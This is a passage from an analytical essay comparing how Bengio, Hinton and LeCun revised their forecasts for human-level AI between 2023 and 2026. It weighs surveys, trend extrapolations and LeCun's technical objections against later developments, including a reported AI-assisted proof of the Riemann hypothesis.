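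The near end of the June interval has a similar problem, since it implies only a 2.5% chance of superhuman AI within five years. In July, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, for a US Senate subcommittee, called arrival within five years "particularly worrisome" because governments and scientists would probably need longer to prepare. Even a 2.5% chance of a catastrophe is a reasonable thing to worry about, but Bengio had also called it "quite possible" that work on system 2 would radically improve AI within a few years. Unless he expected a lot more work to remain after that, 2.5% seems too low.

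### Missing pieces and hidden mountains

The sceptic in the FAQ raises two objections to short timelines. One is that current AI lacks fundamental pieces of intelligence, which could take decades or centuries to find. Bengio agreed that pieces were missing, but replied that companies were spending huge sums on AI, that AI's mastery of language had improved unexpectedly fast, and that researchers were already working on system 2 abilities such as reasoning and understanding cause and effect. His working guess was that a superhuman AI would be a large neural network similar to those of 2023, with additional training for system 2 abilities.

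This reply explains why Bengio no longer expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current systems. It is weaker support for a date, because although money can pay for more experiments and larger models, nobody knew how much of either the missing pieces required.

The other objection is that researchers often climb one mountain only to find another behind it. Bengio had used almost the same image in 2018, when he refused to give Ford a date. Now he answered, "Very true", but said his concern did not depend on scaling and engineering being enough. There might or might not be another major obstacle. Since experts had failed to foresee the recent progress, and the possible harm was so large, he thought it wiser to prepare for fast progress.

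That is a good argument for precaution, much like his case for regulation in early 2022, but it does not support a 95% interval that ends at 20 years. If there might be another major obstacle, and nobody can tell how large it is, a forecaster should leave more than a 2.5% chance that overcoming it will take until after 2043.

### From intervals to trends, 2024 to 2026

Bengio continued to argue that advanced AI could arrive soon. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, July 2024), he answered people who thought AGI was impossible or far off by pointing to AI's rapid progress. But in the following years, when interviewers asked him about dates, he usually talked about trends and scenarios.

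At a Financial Times summit in London in November 2025, Bengio said he did not think anyone could predict where the technology would be in two, five or ten years, although the trends were very clear, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). At Davos in January 2026, he said people must plan for the possibility of human-level AI within the next decade (Sharma, *Davos 2026*, 2026). Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) described a wider set of scenarios from Bengio that month, from one in which AI could, in five years, do most of what people do to others in which unforeseen obstacles would hold it back.

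Bengio explained the five-year estimate on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He said he was "fairly agnostic about timelines" and preferred to look at data. He recommended a graph from METR, a non-profit that measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human engineer. He said AI could complete tasks of about half an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. If the trend continued, he said, AI would reach human level in about five years.

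If a task length of half an hour doubles every seven months, it reaches about 190 hours after five years, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. An AI that could complete most projects of that length would be a capable engineer. But the graph covers software engineering and the planning it involves, not most cognitive tasks. At the World Summit AI conference in Montréal, Bengio made the narrower claim that AI would be "at human level for programming tasks" in five years, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. On the podcast he also warned that progress could slow down, or speed up if AI began to do AI research.

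Five years from January 2026 is early 2031, and a decade is early 2036. Both dates fall within the 2023 interval of 2028 to 2043, so Bengio had not clearly lengthened or shortened his timeline. He had become less precise about it, since he attached no confidence level to either figure, and a forecaster who is "fairly agnostic" should not be 95% sure of a 15-year window. This moved him back towards his position of early 2022, when he argued that nobody could forecast the pace of research, but by 2026 he had several years of measurements to extrapolate.

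He had also lost interest in the arrival of AGI, which he had earlier tried to date. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said it was now "meaningless" to think of AGI reaching human levels, because AI would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways", according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He told the podcast that there would be no AGI moment and that people should track individual skills. He singled out AI research, because an AI as good at it as the best human researchers could speed up progress in every other skill.

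## LeCun's disagreement and the evidence since 2023

LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio but did not announce a new timeline. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he said there was "no question" that AI would surpass human intelligence, but that researchers were still missing essential concepts. A BBC report, reposted by 21st Century Chronicle, summarized his estimate as "years if not decades". That is vaguer than the 50 or 100 years he had suggested to Ford in 2018, and could imply a shorter timeline. But LeCun had argued in 2022 that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive without knowing how many concepts were missing, and in Paris he still did not claim to know.

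### "Preposterously ridiculous"

News outlets disagreed about what LeCun had called "preposterously ridiculous" that day. In the passage the BBC quoted, he was describing the fear that scientists would switch on a superintelligent system and it would take over the world "within minutes". But the BBC report opened by applying the phrase to any fear that AI threatens humanity, as did Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Verdict incorrectly wrote that LeCun had used it to describe warnings about imminent human-level AI.

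LeCun criticized the same view later that year in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He said some people imagined that engineers would switch on an untested superintelligent system, as if an airline had put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight. He expected AI to improve in stages, perhaps reaching the level of a rat first. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect human-level AI in ten years.

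LeCun doubted the nearest dates. In December 2023 he wrote on LinkedIn that he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). This barely conflicted with Hinton's and Bengio's estimates, because both of their ranges began at five years and Bengio's June interval implied only a 2.5% chance of superhuman AI any sooner. Their main disagreement with LeCun was about how likely it was in the 2030s.

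### Bengio's account of all three

On 25 July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that the new systems had led many top researchers, including himself, Hinton and LeCun, to revise their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. He said the three of them now thought it could plausibly arrive "within a few years to a couple of decades".

Bengio spoke for all three again in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), which he presented on 6 December to a forum on AI risk convened by Senator Chuck Schumer. This time the range was "a few years to a few decades", and the subject was AGI, which he defined as matching or surpassing people in most or all knowledge work. A couple of decades from 2023 is about 2043, while a few decades could easily reach the 2050s. Bengio didn't explain the change. He may have widened the range to cover LeCun's view, since Bengio's own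 interval from June left little probability for dates after 2043.

LeCun does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied either range, but his statements fit the wider one better. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said human-level AI would take "at least a decade and probably much more". That October he wrote on X that it would take several years if not a decade, and that he did not disagree with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on this. He thought it could also take much longer. Both statements allow for dates far earlier than 50 or 100 years away, so LeCun's timeline had probably shortened too by 2024, though he did not present this as a change of mind.

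### Which ingredients were missing

In his July testimony, Bengio also described the technical dispute. Hinton believed that researchers probably already knew the ingredients needed for human-level AI. Bengio and LeCun believed that the field had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence but still lacked parts of reasoning. They disagreed about how long the missing parts would take, because Bengio's own research made him think a breakthrough could be close.

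LeCun gave TIME a similar explanation of his split with Hinton: "Geoff believes LLMs are smarter than I believe they are." He admitted that LLMs had surprised him too, but he called them an "off-ramp" from the highway towards truly intelligent machines. If he was right, their rapid progress was weak evidence of how far away such machines were. Hinton and Bengio could treat the jump from earlier models to GPT-4 as progress towards AGI, while LeCun could be just as impressed by it without shortening his timeline.

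### World models and planning

LeCun's objections to LLMs have changed little since 2023. TechSpot reported that he told the Wall Street Journal that LLMs lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

His proposed remedy is a world model, a system that estimates the next state of its surroundings from their current state and a possible action. A robot with a good world model could predict which ways of lifting a full cup would spill it and choose another. LeCun argues that an LLM cannot plan like this because it only produces text one piece at a time. Bengio and Hu had also called for a separate world model in March 2023.

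The objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. An LLM that works through a problem in written steps can try an approach, find that it fails and go back, which is at least a form of planning. But it does this in words and symbols, while LeCun's main examples concern objects and movement.

### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He supported this with a calculation in an interview reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which include nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. At three bytes each, they come to a little under 100 terabytes. In about 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old takes in 115 terabytes through the optic nerves, at about 2 megabytes per second. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level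 AI.

He used different numbers in the Fridman interview, where he put the optic nerves at 20 megabytes per second and the LLM's training text at about 10 trillion tokens, so the child had received dozens of times more data than the LLM. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cited another estimate of about 2 megabytes per second, the rate LeCun now uses. It also noted that the true information content was probably orders of magnitude lower. Most of what the eyes send is repetition, because one moment looks much like the next.

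With the newer figures, the child and the LLM receive about the same amount of data, so the argument has to depend on the kind of data instead. It may still be right, because text rarely describes what everybody already knows, such as how a cup tips over. But children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason and plan using touch and hearing, which carry much less. The conclusion also applies only to text, and leading models have accepted images since GPT-4.

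### Compounding errors

In talks in 2023, LeCun made a more mathematical argument. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance, e, of taking the answer off course. If the model can never get back on course and e is the same for every token, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the chance of an unrecoverable error is 1% per token, an answer of 500 tokens, which is less than a page and a half of a typical book, is right only 0.7% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 61%, but an answer of 5,000 tokens is still right only 0.7% of the time. A model's error rate would have to fall tenfold for it to write answers ten times as long with the same reliability.

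The formula is correct, but its assumptions do not describe LLMs well. Errors are not independent. They cluster in answers based on a misreading of the question, while other answers tend to be mostly right. At an error rate of 1% per token, ten answers of 500 tokens would contain 50 errors. If all 50 are in one answer, the other nine are right.

Many errors are also recoverable. If the model corrects 99 out of every 100, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.01%, and a 500-token answer is right 95% of the time. How often a model can correct its errors depends on whether it has a way to detect them. Tests reliably reveal errors in code, as proof checkers do in mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a historical judgement, so LeCun's argument holds up better there.

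### What other researchers thought

Other AI researchers also shortened their timelines. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked a random subset when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in their summer 2022 survey. The date had moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, but it moved by 13 years soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

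The respondents still expected a longer wait than Hinton and Bengio. Bengio was 97.5% sure that superhuman AI would arrive by the end of the 5-to-20-year window, and the respondents' 50% date falls four years after that. Part of the gap arises because the respondents were asked about "every task", which includes physical work, while Bengio's definitions covered only cognitive tasks.

The answers in these surveys depend heavily on wording. A separate group of respondents estimated when machines could fully automate all human occupations, and their 50% date was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the first group's date for all tasks. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks. The direction of the change between 2022 and 2023 is therefore better evidence than any of the dates. Both dates moved earlier, with the one for occupations moving from 2164 to 2116.

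The fame of the three laureates adds little to the survey evidence. Hinton and Bengio had seen the same public models as the thousands of people who answered the survey, so treating their forecasts as separate evidence is mostly double counting. They also influenced each other. Their Turing Award recognised research that made neural networks work, which takes a different skill from predicting dates, and LeCun, who disagrees with them, shared the award for the same body of work. Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is somewhat more informative because each had reasons to resist it. Hinton had spent decades expecting brain-like designs to be better, and Bengio found it comfortable to believe that the danger was remote. But their main contribution was arguments that others could examine, which a survey does not collect.

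LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. This view doesn't imply that AGI is far off, since Bengio agreed in 2023 that scale might not be enough but still expected human-level AI soon.

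### The forecasts in December 2026

The 5-to-20-year range does not begin until 2028, and LeCun's five years from December 2023 have not ended either. But the results so far can show whether AI has begun to acquire what Bengio and LeCun thought it was missing.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that as recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and that a week before the release they expected one in about 2035. Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

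The proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot reason, and with the argument about compounding errors. According to Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, it is 250,000 pages long. Even one unrecoverable error per thousand pages would have left about 250 errors. But Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they could find and fix errors.

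Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had worked with the AI for months, and Marcus thought that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That is a fair objection to calling Claude an AGI, but a weaker one to the 2023 forecasts, which did not predict AGI by 2026. Bengio had said that reasoning might improve greatly within a few years, and mathematical reasoning did improve greatly.

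The evidence on reasoning favours Hinton and Bengio over LeCun. Companies reached this level of reasoning with large neural networks, backpropagation and reinforcement learning, which researchers already had in 2023. That supports Hinton's view that the ingredients were mostly known. LeCun can rightly reply that training in reasoning was added to LLMs, so scaling alone was not enough. But the addition took only a few years, and he had given no reason to expect it so soon.

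The evidence from the physical world supports LeCun much better. In January 2026 he pointed out that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, but there were still no domestic robots or "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person can (Fortune, 2026). Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas. How much these failures count against the forecasts depends on the definition of human-level AI. An AI that could do nearly all office work and research but could not clear a table might meet Bengio's definition, though LeCun would say it still lacked something basic.

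### LeCun's answer and his present work

LeCun has conceded part of the point. He told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that current AI only replays knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This exception is large because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of an AI takeover, argued after the Riemann proof that similar methods should work for anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. If so, progress in the areas LeCun exempts could speed up progress in the others. But a robot still has to learn from the physical world, which better software can't speed up, and LeCun thinks most of the difficulty lies there.

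LeCun was unmoved by the proof. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. According to *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026), LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive was "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence). The joke works against the claim that superintelligence is already here, which Hinton and Bengio had not made.

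LeCun left Meta in November 2025, partly because the company had decided to concentrate on LLMs. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which he founded to build world models. Brown University (2026) reported that AMI had raised over $1 billion. In the talk covered by that report, LeCun said he wanted to train AMI's systems on images, video, audio and scientific data, and called the industry's bet that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a financial interest in being right, but he held this view long before he founded the company.

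AMI's approach has some early support. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) described a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October. They reported that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That supports LeCun's choice of method, but not a long timeline. If world models are what AI still needs to reach human level, and AMI gets them to work in the next few years, LeCun's approach could produce human-level AI within Hinton's and Bengio's timelines.

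LeCun does not expect superintelligence soon. When asked at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 whether it would arrive in the near term, he said, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). He was 65, so his answer does not rule out the 2040s, but it implies a much longer wait than Hinton or Bengio would now plan for.
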